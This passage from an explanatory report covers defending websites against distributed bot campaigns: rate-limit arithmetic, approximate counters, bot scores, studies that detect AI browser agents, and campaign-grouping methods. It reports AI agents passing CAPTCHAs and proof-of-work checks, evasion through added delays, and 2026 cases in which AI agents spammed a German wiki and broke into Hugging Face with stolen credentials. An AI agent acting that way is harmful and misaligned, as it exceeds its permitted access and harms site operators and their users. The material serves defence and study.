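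Still, the cap slows the campaign from 12,000 requests a minute to about 590. The operator would need 28 hours instead of 83 minutes to work through a list of a million accounts, which gives the site's staff another day to respond. This may be a good tradeoff for a password-reset page, since few people need it urgently. It would be a terrible one for the checkout page on the morning of a sale, and an attacker who only wanted to keep customers off the page could use the cap to do so.

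A site can reduce the harm by reserving part of its capacity. It might keep 300 of the 600 places for browsers that hold a signed cookie from an earlier successful login. If 150 of the 200 honest visitors have one, they all get through. The other 50 compete with the campaign for the remaining 300 places, and only one or two of them succeed. About 151 honest requests get through instead of ten, and the campaign's share falls to about 299. This works only as long as the campaign has few old accounts. For people without a cookie, the site could accept some other scarce token, such as an anonymous allowance or a proof of computing work.

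A cap can also be reached when there is no campaign. If a company announces a data breach, thousands of customers may try to change their passwords within a few minutes. Requests to the page rise just as they would in an attack, so the site has to look at more than the total before it treats the visitors as hostile. A very tight limit on each address can also block legitimate users, though fewer of them, because people in the same household or office often share an address.

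### Counting millions of keys in little memory

A site that counts by address, block, network, page and outcome at once may have to maintain tens of millions of counters. This is less of an obstacle than it used to be. When Let's Encrypt added its limits on zombie clients, its stored timestamps rose from 12.6 million to over 30 million within a week, with no noticeable effect on the speed of its limiter. Very busy networks can save memory by keeping approximate counts.

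*An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003) introduced the count-min sketch, a table of counters with *d* rows and *w* columns. Each row has its own hash function, a formula that assigns every key to a column as if at random. When a request arrives, the program adds one to its key's counter in every row. To estimate a key's count, the program takes the smallest of that key's counters. Other keys that share a counter can only raise it, so the estimate is never too low.

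The error depends on the size of the table. With *w* = *e*/*ε* columns (where *e* is about 2.718) and *d* = ln(1/*δ*) rows, both rounded up, the estimate exceeds the true count by at most *ε* times the total number of requests, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Suppose the site receives a million requests a minute and wants the estimate for that minute to be at most 100 requests too high, with 99% probability. Then *ε* is 0.0001 and *δ* is 0.01, so the table needs 27,183 columns and five rows. With four-byte counters, it takes about half a megabyte of memory.

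That accuracy is enough for the password-reset page, where the estimate would almost certainly lie between 12,200 and 12,300. It is too inaccurate to enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute on each address, because an address that made ten requests might appear to have made 110. Reducing the error to five requests takes only about 11 megabytes. The sketch will never miss an address that exceeds the limit, but it will occasionally flag one that doesn't, so a site might check flagged addresses with an exact counter before refusing their requests.

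Request totals don't show how many visitors sent the requests. One broken program can send 12,000 requests from a single address, so it also helps to count the different addresses that requested a page. HyperLogLog, a method by Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues, estimates this number without storing the addresses. It turns each address into a string of seemingly random bits. About one string in a thousand starts with ten zeros, so if the longest run of zeros at the start of any string is ten, there were probably around a thousand different addresses. A repeated address produces the same string, so it doesn't change the estimate.

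A single run of zeros gives only a rough estimate, so the method divides the addresses among *m* small registers, stores the longest run in each, and combines them with a type of average that limits the effect of extreme values. The standard error is about 1.04/√*m*, so 2,048 registers give an error of 2.3% and take up about 1.5 kilobytes.

In the example, the number of addresses asking for a password reset might jump from 180 to 1,380, far more than a standard error of 2.3% could explain. A count for the whole site would not reveal the same 1,200 addresses, because if a million addresses visit the site, the standard error is 23,000 addresses, 19 times the size of the campaign. To detect the campaign, a rate limiter has to keep a separate count of distinct addresses for each sensitive page.

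### Finding sources that contact many targets

Counting how many different things each visitor accesses can reveal some campaigns. In *New Streaming Algorithms for Fast Detection of Superspreaders*, Venkataraman, Song and colleagues (2005) studied "superspreaders", computers that connect to unusually many others within a short time, as an infected machine does when it looks for new victims. Some superspreaders produced less than 0.004% of the total traffic they examined, so a limit on volume would have missed them.

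Their simpler method hashes each pair of source and destination to a number between 0 and 1, and keeps the pair only if the number is below a threshold *p*. A repeated pair gets the same number each time, so it counts only once. A source with *m* different destinations will have about *pm* pairs in the sample, and the program reports any source with enough pairs there. The operator can, for instance, ask for a 95% chance of catching a source that contacts 500 destinations and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that contacts fewer than 250.

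For a website, the source could be an address or an account, and the destinations could be the user accounts it tries to enter. An address that requests password resets for 500 different people stands out. But in the running example, each session targets only ten people. That many would be odd for a household but not for a university's shared connection, and an operator with more addresses could reduce the number to one.

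The method also works in reverse, to find destinations that unusually many sources contact. Zhao, Kumar and Xu call these super destinations in *Joint Data Streaming and Sampling Techniques for Detection of Super Sources*. They include both pages under a distributed attack and pages that have suddenly become popular.

A compact sketch can give the count for a key someone asks about, but it can't list the keys with high counts. Zhao and colleagues solve this by sampling the traffic to collect likely keys, then looking up each one in the sketch. A website needs this step when it counts by visitor address. Another practical advantage of counting by target is that the website can usually skip the step, because it already has a list of its own pages.

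### One limit across many servers

Large sites run on many servers in different places, which makes limits on addresses easier to enforce than limits on pages. Desgats explains that Cloudflare's network normally sends all traffic from one address to the same data centre, so each data centre can count requests from an address without data from the others. Requests for one page arrive at all of them. If the campaign's 12,000 requests a minute are spread evenly across 50 data centres, each receives 240. A limit of 600 a minute in each data centre would never take effect, although the site is receiving 20 times that number. If each data centre gets a fiftieth of the limit, or 12 requests a minute, it will turn honest users away wherever normal demand is more than three times the average of four requests a minute, even if other data centres have capacity to spare.

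*Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) examined this problem for network bandwidth instead of web requests. In its designs, each limiter measures its own traffic at short intervals and sends the results to a few others chosen at random, which pass them on. Every limiter estimates the total demand from these reports. The limiters can't be both perfectly accurate and immediately responsive, because reports take time to travel.

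They tried three ways of using the estimate:

- In a **global token bucket**, each limiter fills its bucket at the full global rate and removes tokens for its own traffic and for the traffic the others report. In a test with three data streams at one limiter and seven at another, the second took nearly all the bandwidth. The method failed with anything but very frequent updates.
- With **global random drop**, every limiter discards the same fraction of its traffic, namely (demand − limit)/demand. For the password-reset page, with a demand of 12,200 and a limit of 600, that comes to 95%. The method was fair, but with reports every half second it became erratic and needed them ten times as often.
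- With **flow proportional share**, each limiter gets a portion of the global limit that depends on how many active connections it has. This held a limit of 50 megabits a second across up to 490 limiters, and each limiter used only 23 kilobits a second to communicate.

In *Fully Decentralized Emulation of Best-Effort and Processor Sharing Queues*, Stanojević and Shorten criticised such designs as rules of thumb whose behaviour is hard to predict, and proposed two alternatives that they could analyse mathematically.

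The delays matter less when limiting page requests than when limiting bandwidth. At 12,000 requests a minute, a report that is half a second old misses about 100 requests, which a site can tolerate if its limit is per minute. Giving every connection an equal share is a more serious problem, because a campaign with 1,200 connections gets 1,200 times as much as a person with one.

Approximate counters suit this arrangement because servers can combine them without exchanging lists of visitors. A server can add two count-min sketches if they have the same size and hash functions. To merge two HyperLogLog counters, it keeps the larger value from each pair of matching registers, so an address that visited two data centres still counts once.

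A rate limiter must also act on the result quickly. Cloudflare's limiter updates its counters in the background, so requests don't have to wait. When a client exceeds its limit, the system signals every server in the data centre to block it, and each server stores the block's end time. A few excess requests get through before the signal arrives, but the limiter handled attacks of up to 400,000 requests a second on a single domain.

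### Asking clients to slow down

A site that refuses a request because of a rate limit can return status code 429, "Too Many Requests", with a Retry-After header that gives the time to wait. Let's Encrypt's limiter can calculate this wait exactly from its stored timestamp. A well-behaved program waits that long before trying again.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on headers that would let clients slow down before they reach a rate limit. Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller (2026) propose two in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*. One describes the rule, such as 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day, and the other shows how much of the allowance is left. A site can also indicate what a limit applies to, such as a user or a type of request. The proposal isn't yet a standard. Pardue, in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10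 early Httpdir review*, found the design of the previous version sound but judged the document "Not Ready" because of many smaller problems. The May 2026 version was due to expire on 24 November.

Such headers could help with the thousands of shopping assistants that arrive on the morning of a sale, since none of them gains from overloading the shop. But Polli and colleagues warn that throttled clients may all return exactly when the waiting time ends, and suggest varying that time slightly between clients.

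The headers work better for limits on users and pages than for limits on outcomes. Polli and colleagues recommend that servers derive the key only from information in the request and explain how, so that clients can predict which allowance a request will use. A site that counts failed logins can't follow that recommendation, because it learns the outcome only after processing the request. It may also not want to explain its rule.

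A hostile client can ignore the headers or use them to learn how much it can send without being refused. Polli and colleagues therefore advise servers not to reveal to untrusted parties how much traffic they can handle. Their proposal includes a standard message for refusing clients whose request patterns look abnormal, but an agent that reads it learns that the site has noticed the pattern. The site has to keep refusing requests itself unless the agent's own software enforces the wait.

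## Can a site tell that a visitor is an AI agent?

A rate limiter treats requests from people and AI agents alike. If a site could tell the two apart, it could set tight limits for agents without slowing its customers. In several experiments in 2026, researchers recognised almost every agent that used a web browser, but only after training their detectors on the same agents. The defences that websites commonly use did much worse.

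### The evidence in a single visit

A site first receives the visitor's IP address, which can reveal an agent that runs in the cloud. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to websites they had built for the purpose. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which runs in a cloud browser, always came from the same network. The cloud versions of two other agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, came from 35 and 34 different networks, and a reputation service identified at most 2% of their addresses as belonging to data centres. Both products advertise residential proxies. An agent on someone's own computer uses that person's connection.

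The visitor's software then opens an encrypted connection. Its unencrypted opening message lists the encryption methods, protocol versions and optional features that the software supports. Chrome and Firefox send different lists, and a simple script usually sends a list that differs from both. JA4, a widely used method, condenses this message into a short code called a fingerprint. It sorts the optional features first because Chrome shuffles them, as Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whose Agent Are You?*. The fingerprint depends on the software, not the address, so it stays the same when a visitor switches networks.

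ChatGPT Agent had a JA4 fingerprint that no other tool in Fayolle's experiment shared. But the agents on local machines used Chrome, so their fingerprints were mostly the same as those of a person using Chrome. Some details of the opening message reflect the computer more than the agent. For example, the six agents that Kang and colleagues tested fell into two groups by preferred encryption method, probably because the browser chooses the method based on the processor it runs on.

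Request headers are easy to change, but they have to agree with one another. In Kang's tests, 89% of Browser Use's requests contained combinations of headers that a real browser would not send. An example would be an image request marked as coming from outside any web page. AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, named different browsers in different headers in 93% of its requests. Skyvern's headers looked almost like those from a person's browser.

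If the visitor's browser runs the site's scripts, the site can also read properties such as the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. ChatGPT Agent showed a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, an unusual number for a home computer. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports the same two values from a separate experiment. These values describe the cloud machine that the agent runs on, so OpenAI could change them at any time.

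A script can also record typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Wang and colleagues gave seven agents and 56 students the same three tasks: booking a flight, shopping online and replying in a forum. Three agents averaged 1.4 to 9.5 milliseconds between keystrokes, and their gaps were much shorter and more regular than any student's. Three others pasted their text. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, filled in fields without any keystrokes until the researchers told it to type.

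For all seven agents, the mouse pointer jumped to each button at the moment of the click instead of moving across the page. The agents also scrolled in jumps, some going straight to the element they needed and others stopping on the way, probably to look at a new screenshot. These traits separated the agents from students, but other people can share some of them. For instance, password managers fill in fields without keystrokes, and phones have no mouse pointer.

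### How a bot score combines the evidence

Many of these traits mean little on their own. Headers that name Firefox are normal, and so is Chrome's JA4 fingerprint, but a request with both is inconsistent. Commercial services therefore combine the evidence into a score.

Cloudflare treats any request with a bot score below 30 as bot traffic. A score of 1 means the request is automated, and a score from 2 to 29 means it is likely automated, according to Cloudflare's *Building unique, per-customer defenses against advanced bot threats in the AI era* (2025). A request that matches a known pattern, such as the fingerprint of a particular software library, gets a score of 1 without further analysis. Cloudflare also uses these matches to train a machine-learning model that estimates how likely other requests are to be automated. Pope's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* lists the other inputs to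 the score as behaviour, browser properties and checks for known bots such as search crawlers.

In September 2025, Cloudflare announced separate bot-detection models for each customer's site. Each model learns that site's normal traffic and checks for departures from it. On a shopping site, people browse categories, compare products and sometimes put one in the cart. A visitor that opens every product page in alphabetical order and never adds anything to the cart stands out, even if each of its requests would look normal on another site.

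Cloudflare claims that these models flagged 138 million scraping requests on five test sites in 24 hours, and that the existing bot score would have missed 34% of them. The company did not publish how many of the flagged requests came from people, so the 34% could reflect better detection, more false positives or both.

Until August 2026, Cloudflare updated its main model in occasional releases, which gave attackers months to work around each version. It now retrains the model continuously on live traffic. According to Pope, Cloudflare first runs each new version on real visitors, without affecting them, and compares it with the current version. If the new version would score people worse, Cloudflare does not use it. The system also looks at several time periods at once, including a short one to catch sudden bursts and a longer one to catch slow attacks that send only a few requests from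 each address.

This description is Cloudflare's own and includes no accuracy figures. At launch, the system did not yet write its own short-lived detection rules or learn from mistakes that customers report, though both were planned. Pope concedes that a determined attacker will always get through, and says the goal is to make each attempt slow and expensive.

Cloudflare had added more behavioural evidence a month earlier. Its *Introducing Precursor* describes a script that observes visitors throughout a session, because modern bots can look legitimate in short bursts. The signals include mouse movements and keyboard timing, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Precursor Detects Bots and AI Agents Through Continuous Behavioral Analysis* (2026). Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) explains that the company can then change a visitor's score during the session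 or withdraw an earlier pass.

Tracking visitors' behaviour to detect agents also affects the privacy of human visitors. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare expands behavioral tracking to fight AI bots, says user privacy protected* reports that Cloudflare inserts its tracking script into every page of participating sites, and calls this a significant expansion of monitoring.

### CAPTCHAs and other barriers

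Many sites put a barrier in front of suspicious visitors instead of relying on a score alone. A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A proof-of-work check makes the visitor's computer do a small calculation before the page loads.

Fayolle and colleagues compared nine set-ups of this kind in January and February 2026. Each test site asked the visitor to fill in a short form, and a visit counted as a success if the submitted form had the right page number. The table shows how many tools reached the form. The 16 agent configurations are the six agents run with different models and settings. The six conventional tools are three simple download programs and three programs that control a browser by script.

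| Defence | Agent set-ups that got through (of 16) | Conventional tools that got through (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a file that asks bots to stay away | 16 | 5 |
| Filter on the name in the request header | 16 | 5 |
| Anubis, a proof-of-work check | 16 | 3 |
| Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to a CAPTCHA | 14 | 0 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 13 | 6 |
| reCAPTCHA v3, Google's invisible check | 10 | 3 |
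| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA | 4 | 0 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's free blocking | 10 | 0 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Anubis and Prosopo | 4 | 0 |

Two agents got past all nine: OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on the researchers' own computers, and Claude for Chrome with one of the two models they tried. With the other model, Claude for Chrome found the right spot on the Prosopo CAPTCHA but failed to click it. A site shouldn't count on such a mistake, because Kang's experiment later in the year used a newer generation of Claude. ChatGPT Agent solved Prosopo but waited indefinitely at Turnstile.

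The proof-of-work check stopped only the three download programs, which can't run scripts. It may still increase the computing power a large campaign needs, but it doesn't distinguish agents from people. Cloudflare's free blocking stopped none of the conventional tools, even those that sent their real names. The researchers concluded that it blocks only traffic from known data centres, and their requests came from a university.

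Settings meant to hide automation often made an agent easier to detect. Crawl4AI, an open-source crawler, passed reCAPTCHA and Turnstile with its normal settings but failed both in stealth mode. Stealth mode gave the crawler combinations of traits that ordinary browsers rarely have. Sites can benefit from such mistakes for now, but developers can correct them.

### Recognising agents from their fingerprints

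Some agents got past every barrier, but Fayolle and colleagues could still recognise all of them. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to sort 1,370 visits into people, browser automation tools and individual agents. It was right 59.6% of the time using only the address and network, 45.4% using only the JA4 fingerprint, and 80.6% using both. Accuracy was 93.1% with browser properties and headers alone, and 99.3% with all the evidence combined.

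The human visitors in this experiment were the researchers themselves, using two Linux computers. They trained the classifier on four fifths of the visits and tested it on the rest, so the test visits came from the same few machines as the training visits. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognize those machines.

Wang and colleagues had a more varied group of people, since the 56 students used their own computers. Each of the seven agents made 1,000 visits. Classifiers using only browser properties had an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means no mistakes, and those using only behaviour scored above 0.999. Three agents shared a browser fingerprint when they ran on the same computer, so the classifier often confused them unless it had data on how they typed and scrolled.

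Behaviour alone was less reliable on an unfamiliar task. When the researchers trained the classifier on shopping and forum visits and tested it on flight bookings, its F1 score fell to 0.63. Adding browser properties raised the score to 0.97, but the agents' properties mostly described the computers they ran on, and the students had different computers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a person and an agent could easily share a browser fingerprint in practice.

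They also tested Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, and these controls blocked only one of the seven agents, Meta's Manus. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of known bots, so the controls probably recognised it because it identified itself. The comparison favours the researchers' own classifier, which had already been trained on thousands of visits by the same agents. This test and Fayolle's both predate Precursor and the continuously retrained model, and neither measured Cloudflare's paid service.

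Kang and colleagues compared six agents with 30 people and three conventional crawlers, running each agent and crawler 30 times. Their classifier identified every agent and person correctly from behaviour, compared with 77% from the encrypted-connection layer alone. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents sent such similar opening messages and headers that the classifier identified no Gemini visits correctly from these layers.

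The perfect result is partly due to the test setup. All 30 people used one of the researchers' laptops, which made humans easier to recognise from the connection. The result from behaviour relied partly on which pages a visitor had opened, and four of the agents skipped the last exercise in all 30 runs. Many people leave a normal site before the last page, so skipping it would be weaker evidence of an agent there.

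A site also has to decide quickly. In Wang's experiment, the classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best results, or one minute if it could also use browser properties. The agents typically finished a task within three minutes. Kang's classifier had an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests, relying mainly on headers and connection details. In the password-reset example, where each session sends only ten requests, a site that waited for clear behavioural evidence would often decide after the session had ended.

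### Naming the model behind an agent

An agent product combines a language model with software that carries out the model's decisions in a browser. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) asked in *Known By Their Actions* whether a site could tell which model was making the decisions. They ran 14 models with the same agent software on question-answering tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon, and recorded the models' clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and pauses.

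The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96 for the easiest model to recognise, on one set of tasks. Its average over all 14 models was 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Pauses were the most useful evidence. Adding random delays between actions made the classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on visits with similar delays restored most of its accuracy.

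The fingerprint did not carry over to different agent software. In a smaller test with six models, a classifier trained on one agent program did about as well as guessing when tested on another. Training it on visits from both programs restored most of the accuracy. A classifier trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon reached only 0.30, and the reverse gave 0.26. The classifier was also poor at detecting when a visitor used a model it had not been trained on.

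The experiment included no people, so these results apply only after a site has established that the visitor is an agent. They also help attackers as much as defenders. Lugoloobi and colleagues present their method mainly as a threat to users, because a malicious page could recognise the visiting model and choose an attack known to work against it.

| Study | Visitors compared | Best result | Main weakness |
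|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | Six agents, conventional tools and the researchers themselves | 99.3% accuracy with all evidence | Human visits came from two Linux computers |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven agents and 56 students | F1 of 1.00 with behaviour and browser properties | Behaviour alone fell to 0.63 on an unfamiliar task |
| Kang and colleagues | Six agents, 30 people and three crawlers | 100% accuracy from behaviour | One test site, and all the people used the same laptop |
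| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models, no people | F1 of 0.96 for the best single model | Close to guessing after a change of agent software |

### Unknown and changing agents

The classifiers in these studies chose from a list of visitors the researchers had prepared. A live site also receives unlabelled agents, whose operators may not want the site to recognise them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the broad differences between agents and people may extend to new agents, but they did not test this.

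Agents also change often. Several tools in Fayolle's study behaved noticeably differently by the end of its four months, and ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during Wang's study. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the agents, or against an operator trying to imitate a person. They argue that imitating every layer consistently would be expensive, which is plausible but untested. Continuous retraining could help a large provider keep up with new versions, if it can still tell which visits in its training data came from agents.

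### Residential proxies and plain requests

A site that blocks a residential proxy's address also blocks the household behind it. Cloudflare's *Using machine learning to detect bot attacks that leverage residential proxies* gives this as the reason for judging each request by other traits instead of blocking the address.

Cloudflare tries to identify proxy addresses by combining traffic data from its network with data from browsers that solve its challenges. In September 2025, it reported 11 billion requests in a week from millions of addresses that it had linked to residential or commercial proxies. Traffic from a known proxy address is more suspicious, but if the address is residential, some requests may still come from the people who live there.

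An agent that sends plain requests gives the site no browser evidence. Fayolle and colleagues left the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants out of their experiment because these typically fetch pages much as a simple download program does, without running scripts. The site therefore has no screen size, typing or mouse movements to examine. The researchers call such visitors trivial to detect or block, which is true on a page meant only for people.

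Many services, however, are also meant for programs. A weather service expects plain requests from thousands of apps, and a platform for sharing models expects its users to download files by script. On these services, a lack of browser behaviour doesn't distinguish an agent from any other program. In the 2026 campaigns, the agents on the German wiki posted through simple page requests, and much of the Hugging Face break-in consisted of running commands and using stolen credentials. A system that studies mouse movements would have had little to analyse in either case.

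A site could require every visitor to run a script, but that would also shut out legitimate programs. It could instead require the script only on pages that programs have no reason to use, such as a password reset form.

### Agents with honest users

Correctly identifying a visitor as an agent does not show what the agent is doing. Fayolle and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a train ticket for its user, which a railway may well want to allow. Wang's classifier identifies agents regardless of their intent. Automation is also too common on the web to count as a sign of attack.

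A person and an agent can share a single visit. Claude for Chrome works inside the user's own browser and can use the cookies stored there. A customer might log in, ask the agent to compare prices, and then take over again to pay. The typing and mouse movements would change twice, although the same customer was responsible throughout. A site that blocked the session as soon as the behaviour changed would interrupt a genuine purchase.

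Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) acknowledges that a bot's identity alone does not guarantee responsible behaviour. The company now continually checks whether bots on its verified list obey a site's robots.txt file and slow down when the site refuses requests with status code 429. These checks provide evidence about a bot's conduct that a fingerprint can't.

Suppose 5,000 agents visit a shop during the first hour of a sale, and the shop correctly identifies every one as an agent. One reseller controls 1,000 of them, and the other 4,000 each work for a different customer. Blocking all agents would turn away the 4,000 customers, while allowing them all would let the reseller in. Identifying the product or model may not help, because the reseller can use the same popular assistant as everyone else. To find the reseller's 1,000 agents, the shop has to compare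 the visits with one another.

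## How can many quiet sessions be recognised as one campaign?

To find a campaign, a site can watch a total, such as sitewide failed logins, and look for the visitors responsible when it rises. It can also compare visitors with each other and group those that do the same things at about the same time. Both methods have worked against large real attacks, but those attacks used scripts, which are more predictable than agents.

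### Small changes that last

Suppose a site normally gets 20 failed logins an hour, and a campaign adds 25 more, each from a different address. No single address stands out. The total of 45 may look like one busy hour, but failed logins don't usually stay that high all day.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from one hour to the next:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − mean − *k*)

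Here *x*(*t*) is the number of failures in hour *t*, the mean is the normal number, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and never goes below it, so a quiet night can't offset the failures from a later attack. The site raises an alarm when the sum passes a chosen threshold.

Suppose the mean is 20 failures an hour, *k* is 5 and the threshold is 60. On an ordinary day the sum tends to fall by five an hour, so it stays near zero. During the campaign there are 45 failures an hour, so the sum rises by 45 − 20 − 5 = 20 each hour. It reaches 60 in the third hour and passes the threshold in the fourth, after 100 attempts. A campaign that added only ten failures an hour would raise the sum by five each hour and trigger the alarm in the 13th. A simple alarm set at 50 failures in one hour would miss both campaigns.

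Lowering the threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. A single hour with 90 failures would also trigger the alarm, and that many failures might occur when a company makes all its staff change their passwords.

Very slow campaigns can still finish before the sum gets high enough. Haugsness (2008), in *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing*, described a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. That is fewer than seven an hour. On the example site, the sum would rise by 1.75 an hour and pass 60 only in the 35th hour. A person reading the log could have recognised the campaign sooner, because the attempts from different addresses went through usernames in order, starting with "aaa".

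### Password guessing at a research laboratory

*Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (Javed and Paxson, 2013) reports the most thorough test of this approach. SSH is a standard way to log in to a remote computer and run commands on it. Javed and Paxson used SSH login records from 2005 to 2012, covering 2,243 servers and 4,364 users at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States. They wanted to find attacks that a simple rule would miss, so they first removed 7,476 machines that had failed to log in 20 or more times on one server within an hour without ever succeeding.

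Javed and Paxson counted failures in each batch of 100 login attempts rather than in each hour. A busy day then doesn't look like an attack just because more people are logging in. A fast attack also fills batches sooner, so the alarm comes sooner.

On average, seven of every 100 attempts failed. They wanted to detect an increase of ten more failures per 100, so they set *k* to five, following the common rule of thumb of using half the increase, and set the threshold to 20. They calculated that these settings would give about two false alarms a year and detect an attack of that size after five batches, or about a day. By then, the attacker would have made about 50 guesses.

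Predicting the false alarms required a realistic model of honest mistakes. Someone who has forgotten a password often fails several times in a row, so failures cluster and their number varies more than it would if attempts were independent. A beta-binomial distribution, in which the chance of failure itself varies, fitted the records much better than an ordinary binomial one. A defender who assumed independence would expect too few false alarms.

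An alarm shows only that something has changed, so Javed and Paxson next looked for the machines responsible. They removed the machine with the most failures and checked whether the alarm remained. About three quarters of the alarms disappeared because a single attacker had caused each one. They then set aside failures from machines that had previously logged in successfully with the same username or one that differed by a single character.

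Finally, they linked each remaining machine to the servers and usernames it had tried and looked for groups with the same targets. This step, which they did by hand, relies on the attacker's need to coordinate. Machines dividing up one job usually have targets in common, unlike honest users who mistype their passwords.

The detector flagged 99 periods of apparent distributed attack, of which nine were false alarms. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns. In 62 of those 90 periods the machines tried the same set of servers, in 25 they all tried the administrator's username, "root", and in three there was no obvious link. Of the thousands of machines the detector identified as attackers, only 37 were harmless.

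A tool that counted failures separately on each server would have missed every campaign, because the attacking machines averaged about two attempts per server per hour. Counting each machine's activity across the whole laboratory would have caught most campaigns. In one that it would have missed, 1,734 machines tried to get into just five servers in the autumn of 2009, with each machine making fewer than six attempts an hour. In another, 88 machines tried six usernames that all existed at the laboratory, so the attacker had probably studied it beforehand. Two of the 35 campaigns broke in, one apparently without the laboratory noticing.

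Javed and Paxson could check their alarms, but they had no complete list of attacks, so nobody knows how many they missed. The test also works only if the campaign raises the total being measured. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used valid stolen credentials, which cause few failed logins. A site can run the same test on other totals, such as refused requests, new accounts, or the number of different addresses sending password-reset requests.

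### Estimating the share of attacks among logins

The cumulative sum test needs a normal level to compare with, and a large service may never have a day without attacks. *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale* (Herley and Schechter, 2019) cites a count by the network company Akamai that found 43% of login attempts in November 2017 were password guesses. Staff can't find the normal level by labelling a sample of logins by hand. A person can recognise a spam message, but a failed login with a time, an address and a browser name could be an attack or a typing mistake.

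Herley and Schechter avoid labels by assuming that attackers' successful logins are a small fraction of the total and that honest users' habits change slowly, if at all. They assume nothing about how attackers behave, because attackers can change their methods at any time.

Suppose honest login attempts succeed 90% of the time. If a site sees 100,000 attempts in an hour and 45,000 succeed, about 50,000 of the attempts must be honest, since 90% of 50,000 is 45,000. The other 50,000 are probably attacks. The site can make this estimate separately for each country, network or hour, find the part of its traffic with the fewest attacks, and use that part to learn what honest logins look like.

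It can then judge any trait *x*, such as a browser version. If *α* is the honest share of all attempts, then

Observed(*x*) = *α* × Clean(*x*) + (1 − *α*) × Abuse(*x*)

where each term is the share of attempts with that trait in all traffic, honest traffic and attack traffic. The odds that an attempt with the trait is an attack are therefore

(Observed(*x*) − *α* × Clean(*x*)) / (*α* × Clean(*x*)).

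In the example, *α* is 0.5. If a browser version accounts for 2% of honest attempts but 8% of all attempts, the odds are (8 − 1)/1, or seven to one. When the attacker switches to another version, the excess appears in that version instead, and the site doesn't have to train a new classifier. But if the attacker copies the mix of browsers that honest users have, the odds are the same for every version and the trait is useless.

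The method gives odds for a group of logins that share a trait, so it can narrow the search for a campaign's members but not complete it. Both of its assumptions are also weaker than they used to be. An attacker with stolen passwords often succeeds, and in 2016 Microsoft was already detecting millions of attacks a day that used correct passwords. Honest traffic can also change quickly. If thousands of customers start using the same new shopping agent in one week, its browser will appear far more often, and the formula will count the excess as an attack.

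### Grouping accounts that act together

When a campaign is too small to noticeably change a site's activity totals, the site can compare what its visitors do. One common measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of different actions two accounts share divided by the number of different actions either took. If two accounts each take ten different actions and share eight, they took 12 different actions between them, and their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. If they share only one, their similarity is 1/19, or 0.05.

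*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that used this measure at Facebook and Instagram. Two actions match if they occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour, and have the same target or come from the same internet address. SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity is high enough, and treats all accounts connected by these links, directly or through other accounts, as one group. Two members of a group may therefore not be similar to each other.

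Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, which makes about 180 quadrillion possible pairs of accounts, too many to compare. SynchroTrap therefore compares only accounts that share an address or a target, separately for each type of activity. Facebook ignored groups of fewer than 200 accounts to avoid punishing honest users. The table shows what the system found in August 2013.

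| Activity | What the accounts had in common | Campaigns | Accounts | Accounts confirmed as malicious in a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following people on Instagram | Person followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | Internet address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | Internet address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

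Facebook's other defences had missed about 1.9 million of these accounts, although there was no earlier system to compare with for apps and photos. Facebook's security staff checked the samples by hand, which gives good evidence that SynchroTrap rarely flagged honest users but can't show how many campaigns it missed.

SynchroTrap was also slow. Its daily comparisons took a few hours, and combining a week of them took about 15 more hours. That is fast enough to cancel fake likes, but the agents at Hugging Face went from their first command to administrator rights in less than 13 hours.

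An attacker can avoid detection by spreading actions over more time or more targets. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one target without being similar enough to link. With their example values of a week of data and one-hour windows, that limit is more than 10^49 accounts, which is too high to be useful in practice. Their economic argument is more convincing. Customers who pay for likes usually want them by a deadline, and an attacker has a limited number of machines, so the accounts tend to act together.

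### A limit on the whole group

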